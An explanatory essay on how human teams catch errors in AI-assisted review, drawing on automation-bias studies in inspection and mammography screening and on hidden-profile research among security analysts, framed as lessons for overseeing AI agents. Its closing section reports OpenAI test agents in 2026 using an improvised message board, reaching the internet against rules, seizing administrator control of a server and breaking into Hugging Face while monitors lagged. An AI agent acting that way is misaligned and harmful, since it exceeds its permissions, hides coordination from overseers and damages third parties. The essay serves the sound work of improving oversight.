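A team that reviews an AI agent's work may first see the results of a machine's check, for example when another agent has read the code and highlighted suspicious lines. The experiment closest to this situation is in *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023). Forty-two students searched images of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. Half of them worked alone, and the other half received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected and marked first. The researchers had scripted the marks, and the robot only pretended to take pictures.

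The robot correctly marked 91 of the 96 defects. The five it missed were all in the last of four blocks, where it marked the other 19. People working alone found an average of 4.23 of the five missed defects, and people who saw the robot's marks found 3.30. The formula gives the same drop if people who saw the marks copied the robot's verdict about 22 per cent of the time.

The two groups searched about the same area for about the same time, and both said they had worked hard and felt responsible. Cymek and colleagues suspect that those with the robot looked at the boards less attentively. Alternatively, the red marks may have drawn people's eyes away from unmarked defects, which would make this a problem of attention more than motivation. The difference in defects found was significant only on a one-sided test, so the experiment needs repeating with more people.

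Even with this loss, using the robot would be a good decision. Assuming people left its correct marks in place, each team missed an average of 1.70 of the 96 defects, while a person working alone would miss about 19. If the people in these teams had checked as well as those working alone, the teams would have missed only 0.77. Showing people the robot's marks may therefore have more than doubled the number of defects that escaped both checks, although the teams still caught over 98 per cent.

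Circuit boards are simpler to review than code, since a reviewer can recognise a crack at a glance but may have to understand several files to see why a permission is dangerous. But the pattern of failure is more realistic than in the simulated mammograms, because a good AI reviewer will usually still flag most problems while missing a few, so its marks will look normal when it fails.

### What blinding buys and what it costs

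Hiding the first result from the second reviewer protects their chance of catching what the first reviewer missed. How much this helps depends on how often people would otherwise copy an all-clear, which seems to vary widely. The effect was large with the chemicals, moderate with the robot, and too small to detect with the simulated mammograms.

People may also copy alarms more readily than all-clears. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) reports that, at women's first screenings in England, second readers agreed with a colleague's decision to call a woman back for tests 74.7 per cent of the time if they could see it and 69.8 per cent if they couldn't. Seeing a colleague's all-clear made no difference. Copied alarms don't cause misses, but they can prevent a useful disagreement. All the screening centres sent disagreements to further readers,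 but only some also did so when both readers wanted to call the woman back. At the others, no further reader saw the case if the second reader had copied the first one's decision to call her back. The centres weren't randomly assigned to show or hide the first reader's decision, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

Blinding the second inspector did not slow pairs down in Cymek's experiments. Blinded pairs spent a combined 15.31 seconds on each image, and unblinded pairs spent 16.04. In the unblinded pairs, second inspectors saved a little time by seeing the marks, but first inspectors took longer. Seeing the first review could save much more time on a long pull request, because a second reviewer who trusts the first can skip whole files. It is unclear whether pairs did better because there were two people or because they spent twice as long, since nobody worked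 alone for double the time.

False alarms are a bigger problem, particularly when faults are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 code changes are unsafe, each reviewer catches 70 per cent of those and wrongly objects to 5 per cent of the safe ones, and any objection stops a change. Adding a second independent reviewer raises the number of unsafe changes caught from 14 to about 18, and the number of wrong objections from 49 to about 96. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) found that a blinded second reader added 82 detected cancers and 530 false positives in 99,013 Dutch breast screenings. The extra false alarms may well be acceptable when screening for cancer, but probably aren't when checking a user manual for spelling mistakes.

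An unblinded second reviewer can remove false alarms as well as avoid adding new ones, as Bertović's participants did. Cymek's experiment gave people no false alarms to remove, because the scripted marks were always correct, so it can't show how many false alarms a real unblinded pair would have.

The third drawback of hiding the first result is lost context. If a security specialist has written that a folder has held customer passwords since last week, hiding that comment from the next reviewer removes the most useful fact on the page. Seeing earlier work can also help people build on it. *Expertise determines frequency and accuracy of contributions in sequential collaboration* describes studies in which people saw the previous person's judgement and could correct it or leave it alone. The final judgements were about as accurate as the average of the same number of independent judgements,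 and sometimes more accurate. Cymek suggests that trainees could check after a fairly good but imperfect colleague. They would learn where to look from the correct marks, and see from the missed targets that their own check matters.

Reviewers can keep most of this context and still check independently if they record their own verdict before seeing the first one. German rules for manual ultrasonic tests of reactor components work roughly this way. An inspector for the plant owner and another for the authority test separately, then compare the results and discuss them until they sufficiently agree. EU law also requires two people to verify certain AI identifications separately. In code review, the software could hide a colleague's approval and comments until the second reviewer had submitted a decision. The software would have to enforce this, because relying on reviewers not to look is a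 weak form of blinding. The second readers in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* only tried not to look at their colleague's opinion, since full blinding was too complex for the screening practice of the time.

Many second checks are much weaker than this. Practitioners from industries such as chemicals told Bertović that a second inspector usually gets involved only after the first has found a defect, and often just reads the report. Such a check can correct a false alarm, but nobody re-examines the components the first inspector passed.

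## Radiologists of different experience reading mammograms with AI

European guidelines for breast screening recommend double reading, in which two people examine every mammogram. But *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries struggle to find enough radiologists for it, which is a large part of why hospitals want AI to take over some of the reading.

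Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, describe screening at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm. Two radiologists read each image without seeing each other's verdict. If both consider it normal, the woman gets the all-clear. If either sees something suspicious, two radiologists, not necessarily the original readers, discuss the case and decide by consensus whether to recall her for more tests. Elsewhere the meeting can include someone of higher rank, as in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, where the two original readers met with a programme director.

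A second reader adds less than one might hope. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, first readers caught 63.5 per cent of cancers and second readers 67.8 per cent. If their misses had been independent, they would together have flagged about 88 per cent, but the final decisions caught only 74.0 per cent. Arbitrators, who settled the disputed cases, recognised 91.2 per cent of the cancers they reviewed, so even if they had reviewed all of that 88 per cent, the final decisions would still have caught about 80 per cent. The two readers must therefore often have missed the same cancers, some of which may have been barely visible.

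*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes three ways to use AI in this process. AI can replace one of the two readers. It can sort images by risk, so that radiologists give less attention to low-risk ones. Or it can show a radiologist its marks and scores before the radiologist decides. Sorting may influence radiologists without their realising it, because cancer is more common than usual among the images they receive, which can change how readily they flag an image. Showing marks and scores involves the most interaction between the radiologist and the AI.

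### Who follows a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how an AI's suggestions influenced 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast findings. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting categories, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which made the system seem reliable. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

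The table shows the results. Group sizes are from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and years of experience are from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

| Radiologists | Number | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
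| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Readers at every level of experience deferred to the AI, and even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right where the AI was wrong. Experience made a large difference on those cases but almost none on the others. If an AI in clinical use were wrong on 1 image in 100 and readers behaved as they did here, the inexperienced group would score 79.1 per cent overall and the very experienced group 81.9 per cent. A hospital that compared only these totals might conclude that senior readers add too little to justify their higher salaries.

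*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these percentages to clinics, because the readers were responding to a simulated product. The experiment also compared readings of different mammograms, so some of the drop could come from harder images. It shows that juniors defer to AI more than seniors do, but everyone worked alone, so it doesn't show what happens when a junior and a senior have to agree.

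AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a more recent experiment in which ten people read 60 cases unaided and read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 per cent. But when the AI had wrongly marked a healthy woman's image, readers became better at recognising it as healthy, and specificity rose from 21 to 39 per cent. Low scores next to the AI's marks may have reassured them. In one published example, the marks had scores of only 10 to 35 per cent, and the number of readers who wanted to recall the woman fell from six to two.

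In this pilot study, the AI led readers to make omission errors by failing to flag some cancers. Eye-tracking showed that readers looked at the missed cancers slightly less with the AI than without it (0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47). This difference seems too small to explain such a large drop by itself. As with the simulated mammograms in the laboratory, readers probably looked at some of the cancers without recognising them.

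Experience seems to help more against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63.3 per cent of healthy brain scans as unremarkable when unaided, but only 23.3 per cent when an AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 63.3 per cent as unremarkable in both cases. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

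Juniors also have better reasons to follow the AI. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, the AI was right in 67 per cent of its disagreements with junior residents and 55 per cent of those with consultants. A junior who always deferred to it would therefore have gained more than a consultant who did the same. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported a study in which an AI workflow mostly helped general radiologists and made no significant difference to breast specialists. Training juniors simply to distrust the AI would lose much of this benefit.

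### How consensus meetings treat the machine's flags

A team might correct these individual tendencies or make them worse. In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at the Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and a commercial AI independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it to reach a consensus, and they could see the AI's score and the area it had marked. Because all three read every mammogram, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found. The two radiologists' flags led to 250 cancer diagnoses, compared with 261 for one radiologist and the AI, 246 for the AI alone, and 269 for all three readers.

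These totals don't show how the meetings responded to the AI's flags. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a 2025 follow-up by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, examined this by grouping 5,489 discussed cases according to who or what had flagged them.

| Who flagged the case | Cases discussed | Women recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
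| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25.0% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% |

A woman was about three times as likely to be recalled at the meetings when a single radiologist had flagged her as when only the AI had. Yet the AI's flags led to the detection of twice as many cancers from a third as many recalls.

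This comparison is a little unfair to the radiologists in the meeting. When only the AI had flagged a case, two colleagues had looked at the image and seen nothing, whereas when only one radiologist had flagged it, just one colleague had seen nothing. Dembrower and colleagues suggested in the original paper that knowing about the two negative readings made the meetings somewhat more likely to dismiss the case. A group that simply counted its colleagues' votes would behave this way even if it had no particular distrust of AI.

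The cases with two flags make a better comparison, since only one reader disagreed each time. The meetings recalled 57.2 per cent of women when both radiologists had flagged the case and the AI hadn't, and 38.6 per cent when the AI and one radiologist had. The recalled women in the latter group were ten times as likely to have cancer. In an account by Capio St Göran, the trial hospital, Dembrower explains that radiologists tend to agree and see the same things. The hospital's headline, that ten times as many cancers are found when AI has flagged an image, is easy to misread, because the tenfold difference is in the share of recalled women who had cancer. Adding the AI to two radiologists raised the number of cancers found by 8 per cent, from 250 to 269.

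The 22 per cent figure covers only the 86 women the meetings recalled, so it doesn't show whether they should have recalled many more of the other 1,800 whom only the AI had flagged. The radiologists may have picked out the few convincing cases and correctly dismissed the rest. If they had recalled women flagged only by the AI at the 14.2 per cent rate they used for a single radiologist's flag, they would have recalled about 181 more. Finding about six cancers among those extra women would have matched the 3.4 per cent yield of that radiologist's flags. Whether they would have found that many depends on what was in the dismissed images. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers acknowledge these images may just have contained signs that are harder for a radiologist to see. They planned to check how many of the women later developed cancer.

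### What the meetings dismissed

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took past mammograms from two London screening centres and replaced the second reader's verdict with an AI's. Pairs of readers then arbitrated the cases as they normally would. The researchers knew which women were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months of their mammograms.

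In 371 women, cancer surfaced between screenings or at the next one. Before arbitration, the AI or the first human reader had flagged 124 of these women, while at least one of two human readers had flagged 51. After human pairs arbitrated, only 31 and 21 were still flagged, which cut the lead of reading with AI from 73 women to 10.

Some of those dismissals were reasonable on the evidence the pairs had. The pairs overruled 93 of the AI's correct recalls, and the researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of them. In 36 of those 84, the AI had marked the wrong place, so anyone who examined the marked spot would have found nothing. In another 24, the AI had marked only the cancer, and these were the clearest missed opportunities. Arbitration also raised specificity from 88.2 to 96.8 per cent when AI was the second reader, sparing roughly 3,900 healthy women a recall, so a rule that the pair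 must always follow the AI would have been much worse.

People may also check an AI's work harder than a colleague's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) showed second readers a first reading by either an AI or a radiologist. The odds that they would correct a wrong reading were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Telling them who or what had made the first reading raised their correction rate from 13.6 to 19.1 per cent. But most of the difference between the AI and the radiologists came from false alarms, many of them on harmless calcifications, so the AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot. The second readers also dismissed 13 of the AI's correct marks.

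How often an AI raises flags probably also affects whether people go along with them, since people have less reason to ignore a warning that is rare and often right. The AI in Stockholm flagged about 5.5 per cent of the images. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German system with a "safety net" that warned radiologists when they were about to pass a highly suspicious image. It was triggered in only 1.5 per cent of examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings they saw, and the accepted warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Accepting a warning only sent the case for further discussion, so the acceptance rate isn't comparable with Stockholm's recall rate.

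Software teams that use one AI to review another's code must also decide how to handle flags that only the AI raised. They can learn from their dismissals much faster than a hospital can, because they don't have to wait years for a problem to appear. Each month, a team could have someone thoroughly test the code behind a random sample of dismissed flags. A flag that names the exact line and the input that causes the failure should also be harder to dismiss wrongly than a general warning.

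### Cancers found and work saved

Screening results mostly suggest that people do better with AI, though experiments with many planted errors could suggest the opposite. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each image, and it also marked suspicious areas for them.

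According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, reading with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary double reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily better, because some would never have caused harm. Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which are not detected at screening but are found before the next round.

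In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. AI was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but the difference was too uncertain to show that it was better. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5 per cent against 73.8 per cent, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. The extra cancers found at screening far outnumber the reduction in interval cancers, so some of them would probably have surfaced more than two years later or not at all.

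MASAI changed both the number of readers and what they saw, so we can't tell which change helped. It does show that a well-designed arrangement can use fewer human readings without losing accuracy. The Stockholm hospital replaced one of its two readers with AI in June 2023. Nicholls, in *One AI, one radiologist*, reports that recalls then fell by 26 per cent and the cancer detection rate rose by 12.2 per cent. These figures are a before-and-after comparison from the hospital's own presentation, so other changes may have contributed.

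How much work AI saves depends on how it is used. In MASAI, radiologists did 48,444 fewer readings and held only 65 more consensus meetings, according to DocWire News' *AI Screening Accuracy in MASAI Trial Reduced Screen-Reading Time for Mammography*. When Warren and colleagues used AI as a full second reader, human readings halved but arbitrations rose by 53 per cent. They estimate that this would still save 40 per cent of reading time if an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading. But much more of the remaining work would be settling disagreements with the AI, the part that human pairs seem to find hard. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes a trial of nearly 700,000 women that will test whether one specialist plus AI is enough for most images.

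### Whether mixing experience levels helps

None of this evidence compares teams of mixed experience with teams of similar experience. The Stockholm radiologists had between 5 and 32 years of experience, but the hospital paired them by availability.

In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) combined several radiologists' independent verdicts on the same mammograms using fixed rules, such as a majority vote. The combined verdicts identified more cancers and produced fewer false alarms than those of single radiologists. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) found that pooled diagnoses from groups of non-specialists were more accurate than those of individual specialists.

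However, Kurvers and colleagues found that pooling works best when the people involved are similarly accurate. For example, if three independent readers are each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time, which is better than any of them alone. If one reader is instead right 96 per cent of the time and the other two 72 per cent, the average is still 80 per cent and the majority is right 90.5 per cent of the time. But the team would do better to follow its best member, because the two weaker readers sometimes outvote the strong one when she is right.

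That argument is about combining verdicts, but spreading experienced people across teams makes it more likely that someone in each team notices a problem in the first place. Suppose two very experienced and two inexperienced radiologists from Dratsch's experiment all face a wrong suggestion, and assume for simplicity that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one member of a pair is right is 70.3 per cent for two seniors and 35.7 per cent for two juniors, an average of 53.0 per cent. For a mixed pair it is 56.3 per cent. Mixing always gives a better average in this calculation if the two kinds of reader miss problems with different probabilities, a and b, because both members of a mixed pair miss a problem with probability ab, which is smaller than the unmixed pairs' average of (a² + b²)/2.

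The advantage is only 3.3 percentage points, and the team has to recognise which member is right. In about 11 per cent of these cases, only the junior would be right. If the junior always deferred or never spoke up, the mixed pair would be right 45.5 per cent of the time, the same as the senior alone. Unmixed pairs can waste their knowledge too. They would be right only 32.7 per cent of the time on average if they settled every disagreement by tossing a coin.

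Real readers' mistakes wouldn't be independent, especially if both had seen the same wrong suggestion from the AI. Both might then wrongly clear the same mammogram, and in double reading they wouldn't meet to discuss it because they agreed. A hospital that wants the benefit of pairing a senior reader with a junior one should therefore hide the AI's suggestion from at least one of them until that person has recorded a verdict. A wrong suggestion is more likely to mislead the junior, which is a reason to hide it from them even though the senior reads better unaided.

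## Security analysts who each hold part of the evidence

Unlike two radiologists reading the same mammogram, security analysts often have different evidence. A large organisation's network produces far more activity than one person can watch, so each analyst watches part of it. An attacker who moves slowly may leave only one small trace in each part, and each trace can look isolated or harmless even when all of them together would reveal the attack. *Information Pooling Bias in Collaborative Cyber Forensics* (Rajivan, 2014) cites the theft of millions of customers' card details from the American retailer Target, where the intruders were in the network for a long time before anyone noticed. An AI agent that works across many systems can leave equally scattered traces.

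Security teams usually divide the work into tiers. Detection software raises alerts, many of them false. Triage analysts go through these, in some workplaces at one every two minutes, and write reports on the suspicious ones. Colleagues check the reports before passing them up (escalating them) to a senior analyst, who compares reports from several people, decides whether they belong to one larger attack and chooses a response. Forensic analysts do something similar with evidence from a longer period. Attacks can also outlast shifts, so the analyst who saw the first trace may have gone home before the second appears, and the next analyst will know about the first only if it was included in the handover.

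Employers can discourage analysts from sharing evidence. Rajivan describes organisations that give bonuses and promotions for attacks that analysts detect on their own, so analysts have a reason to keep a clue to themselves in case it helps them find the next attack. Even people with no reason to hide anything tend to leave out information that only they have.

### Two reassuring facts and three worrying ones

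Suppose three analysts meet to decide whether an agent's overnight activity is a problem. All three know that a manager approved the job and that the agent has done it for a month without trouble. Each also knows one thing that the others don't. The first saw the agent open a folder that the job doesn't require, the second saw a new administrator account appear on a server, and the third saw an unusually large transfer to an unfamiliar address. Any of these could be innocent. Each analyst arrives with two reasons to relax and one to worry, so if they give every fact equal weight, each considers the activity harmless, even though together they have three reasons to worry and two to relax.

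This is a hidden profile, a problem that a group can solve only by pooling facts that each member holds alone. If the analysts voted, they would unanimously choose the wrong answer. Giving more weight to confident voters wouldn't help, as *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* shows with a similar example about three people judging a suspect. Pooling radiologists' verdicts can work because their mistakes partly cancel out, but these analysts all make the same mistake for the same reason.

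Shared facts are more likely to come up in discussion even if nobody is biased, simply because more people can mention them. Suppose each analyst has a 20 per cent chance of mentioning any particular fact they know in any five minutes. A fact that all three know then has a 49 per cent chance of coming up in that time, compared with 20 per cent for a fact that only one knows. On average, the team will take about 14 minutes to hear both reassuring facts and about 44 minutes to hear all three worrying ones. If the meeting ends after half an hour, there is a 96 per cent chance that both reassuring facts have come up, but only a 40 per cent chance that all the worrying ones have. The team may then close the case and not raise the alarm until something else happens.

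Real groups also have biases that make this worse. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), a study of AI facilitators for group decisions, describes two from earlier research. Groups bring up shared information more often than private information, and people are more likely to share facts that support the option they already favour. An analyst who thinks the agent is harmless will therefore tend to mention the manager's approval and leave out the odd folder. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* notes that groups also repeat shared arguments more often. By the third mention, the approval may seem like more evidence than it is.

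In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined the results of 65 studies of hidden profiles. They found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were split among members than when every member had all of them, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. The size of this effect depends on whether "eight times" refers to probability or odds. If 80 per cent of fully informed groups get the answer right, dividing the probability by eight means that 10 per cent of groups with split facts will get it right, while dividing the odds by eight means that 33 per cent will. Meta-analyses often report odds, so the smaller effect is quite possible.

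Researchers also design these problems so that the shared facts mislead. At work, facts that everyone knows usually support the right conclusion, so most meetings won't go wrong in this way. The meta-analysis is most relevant to slow or well-hidden threats, where the obvious facts look fine and each warning sign is in a different place. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), which applies this research to groups of AI agents, concludes that a group can possess a fact without having it available when it decides.

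### Thirty teams and two scattered attacks

Rajivan tested whether this happens when people look for cyber attacks. Rajivan and Cooke later published the work as *Information Pooling Bias in Collaborative Security Incident Correlation* (2018). Ninety people, recruited around a university campus, formed 30 teams of three and learned the basics of computer networks and attacks. In each of two sessions, every member got eight reports of suspicious events, read them alone for ten minutes, then discussed them with the team for 25 minutes. The team had to identify the large attacks behind the reports.

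Four of each person's eight reports concerned attacks that at least one teammate also had a report on. Two were pieces of two larger attacks, each split across all three members so that nobody could recognise it alone. The other two were unrelated events that the team was supposed to ignore. The experimenters told participants that their reports differed and might be connected, which is a stronger hint than analysts usually get at work.

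In the first session, when all teams used PowerPoint slides, 63.1 per cent of their mentions were about the shared attacks and 16.3 per cent were about the scattered ones, a ratio of almost four to one. Members held twice as many reports of shared attacks as of scattered ones, so the ratio would have been two to one if they had mentioned all their reports equally often. The actual ratio was about twice that. Teams that talked more about the scattered attacks tended to find more attacks overall (correlation of 0.38).

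In the second session, ten teams kept the slides, ten used a wiki where they could look up one another's reports, and ten used a visual tool Rajivan had designed for the purpose. The maximum score was 18, apparently with 12 points for shared attacks and 6 for scattered ones.

| Tool | Mentions of shared attacks | Mentions of scattered attacks | Score for shared attacks | Score for scattered attacks | Total |
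|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides | 63.1% | 18.5% | 9.6 | 1.8 | 11.4 |
| Wiki | 67.2% | 17.4% | 11.0 | 0.8 | 11.8 |
| Visual tool | 50.3% | 30.1% | 10.5 | 3.7 | 14.2 |

The wiki made everyone's reports available but didn't help teams find the scattered attacks. Teams found fewer of them with the wiki than with slides, although the difference wasn't significant. Analysts need a reason to look up a teammate's report, and someone with one harmless-looking piece of an attack doesn't know that the other pieces exist.

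The visual tool showed each report as a card and drew lines between related cards. It greyed out reports that the team had discussed for a while and highlighted others, and members could hide reports they had finished with. Rajivan's explanation is that people mention a fact more readily when they can connect it to something, and that they keep returning to facts already on the screen. Teams using the tool discussed shared and unshared reports in close to the proportions they held them. The tool seems to have removed the extra preference for shared facts, and participants didn't find the work any more demanding.

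However, Rajivan drew the lines by hand from the scenario, so the tool showed teams which reports belonged together, which was a large part of what they were supposed to work out. The teams may have found more scattered attacks because they discussed their reports better, or because the screen gave them some of the answer. The experiment tested all three features at once, so it can't separate these explanations. Comparing the full tool with one that only greyed out discussed reports would help.

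A real tool would also make some wrong connections and miss some right ones. A language model could now read every analyst's reports and propose connections, but people would then have to judge the proposals. In the small test mentioned at the start, expert reviewers accepted fabricated threat reports about as often as real ones, which gives some reason to doubt that people would judge the proposals well. A more modest version might work better. Before the team closes a case, the software would list the reports that nobody has mentioned, without having to identify which ones matter.

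Most of the participants were new to the subject, and experienced analysts might recognise a suspicious piece of evidence sooner. But the participants had no bonuses to protect and only 24 reports to get through, so professionals wouldn't necessarily share more.

### How many threats a team finds, and how soon

Rajivan counted the attacks found by the end of a session, so the experiment measured the share detected but not how quickly they were detected. Most research on the make-up of teams has the same limitation. Speed matters because two teams might each detect nine attacks out of ten, but a team that does so within an hour could prevent most of the damage, while one that takes a month might be too late. To measure speed, researchers have to record the time between the first evidence appearing and somebody raising the alarm.

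A larger team can watch more of a network, so somebody will probably see the first trace sooner, but it may take longer for that trace to come up in discussion. In the earlier example, a fact known to everyone has a 49 per cent chance of coming up in five minutes if the team has three members and an 83 per cent chance if it has eight. In the team of eight, a fact known to only one person still has at most a 20 per cent chance, and probably less because more people share the speaking time. This fits the research summarised in the heart-rate study, which found that larger groups talked for longer and spent more of that time on shared information, but did not necessarily make better decisions.

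**Overlap of expertise.** If two of the three analysts know each worrying fact instead of one, the average time until all three facts have come up falls from 44 minutes to 23. Each analyst also starts with two reasons to worry and two to relax, so nobody begins convinced that the agent is harmless. However, two people then have to watch every part of the network. An organisation could limit the overlap to a few places where early signs are most likely, such as new administrator accounts.

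Some variety in skills also helps. In an earlier experiment that Rajivan describes, participants had training in different kinds of alerts, and those who worked as a team did better on new and difficult alerts than those who worked as a loose group. In a computer simulation by Rajivan and colleagues, analysts solved more alerts when they looked for partners with different skills. The simulation is weaker evidence because its rules let analysts acquire skills from their partners, so a partner with the same skills had little to offer by design.

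Differences of opinion at the start may matter more than differences in skill. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose between four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever chose the best candidate, and groups that began with a disagreement did better. People who already agree have little reason to go through the rest of their facts. A security team could therefore ask every analyst to write down a judgement and their most worrying fact before the meeting.

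**Assigned roles.** If nobody naturally disagrees, a team can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that did so made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal conflict. According to the paper, the benefit may be smaller when the facts are more deeply hidden. This seems plausible, since a devil's advocate who questions the team's conclusion still can't mention a folder that only a colleague has seen.

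More commonly, teams divide the work by role. Buchler and colleagues (2018), in *Cyber Teaming and Role Specialization in a Cyber Security Defense Competition*, studied eight student teams of eight people, who defended a simulated company's network for two days while professional-style attackers tried to break in. Teams whose members covered more skills and roles were better at keeping the company's services running. But when the researchers considered experience, collaboration and the number of roles together, teams with fewer roles and teams with more experience scored better on incident response, which required them to identify and report the attackers' activity.

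The competition didn't score how long teams took to notice an intrusion, although the paper's abstract says that collaboration, experience and specialised roles predict "timely detection". The nearest measure is incident response, where specialised roles were associated with worse performance. With eight teams and three predictors, one unusual team could change any of these results, so I wouldn't conclude that either specialists or generalists detect attacks earlier.

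How much a team talks is also a poor guide. An earlier study of the same competition found that members of the best teams interacted relatively little with one another and with their captain, according to *Cybersecurity teams that don't interact much perform best* (2018). Buchler told Defense One that members of successful teams had divided up the tasks and already knew what to do (*In cyber defense, sometimes communication is overrated*, 2018). In the later competition, teams that collaborated less again seemed to do better against the attackers, though the model's estimated probability of this was only about 88 per cent. Doing badly could also cause more talk, because a team whose server has just gone down has more to discuss. Neither study recorded whether teams mentioned facts that only one member knew, which is what matters in a hidden profile.

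When junior analysts decide what to escalate to senior ones, evidence can be lost before anyone meets to discuss it. Suppose three triage analysts each see one weak sign of an attack, and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of escalating it. The senior analyst will receive all three signs only one time in eight. A busy team can't escalate everything, but it could store dismissed signs where the senior analyst can later search for the same server or account. The competition study can't show what leadership adds, because observers' ratings of leadership were so closely correlated with their ratings of collaboration that Buchler and colleagues had to leave leadership out of the analysis.

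**AI members.** *Who/What is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021) tested teams of three that sent police, fire and hazardous-materials crews to emergencies in a simulated city. The score depended on how quickly the right crews arrived. Ten teams had three people, ten had two people and an AI, ten had one person and two AIs, and ten had three AIs. The all-AI teams scored highest and the all-human teams lowest, with no significant difference between the two kinds of mixed team.

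This is weak evidence about noticing threats, because the simulation announced every emergency on the screen. The AI had also practised the task over 200,000 rounds, while the people had read a page of instructions. The mixed teams' higher situational awareness scores have a similar explanation, because the researchers calculated them from whether crews arrived together and in the right order. People in mixed teams rated their team's shared understanding about 41 per cent lower than people in all-human teams did. The AI couldn't send messages, so its teammates couldn't ask what information it had.

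None of these studies varied a team's composition and measured how long the team took to notice a hidden threat. The best-supported guess is that composition affects detection time mainly through who holds the early signs and whether anyone is responsible for combining them. An experiment could test this fairly easily by giving Rajivan's teams their reports one at a time and recording when they raised the alarm.

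### Who noticed OpenAI's agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. The account of what people noticed comes from OpenAI's own technical report.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents accessing the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

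On 5 July, after an internal server had failed, another alert led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline that day and added restrictions on 5 and 6 July. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July.

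Only part of this resembles a hidden profile. The responders on 27 June already knew about both the message board and the movement through the network, so they let the evaluation continue more because of their judgement than because they lacked facts. The leaders in July lacked a fact that others in the company had known for weeks, but it is unclear whether they would have kept the evaluations closed had they known it. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

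How quickly OpenAI detected the problem depends on what counts as detection. The first alert came within a day of the agents first compromising the server on 26 June, and a company that recorded only that interval would have considered its monitoring excellent. But responders did not recognise the administrator-level compromise until 5 July, nine days after it began. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, 55 days after the message board was first observed.

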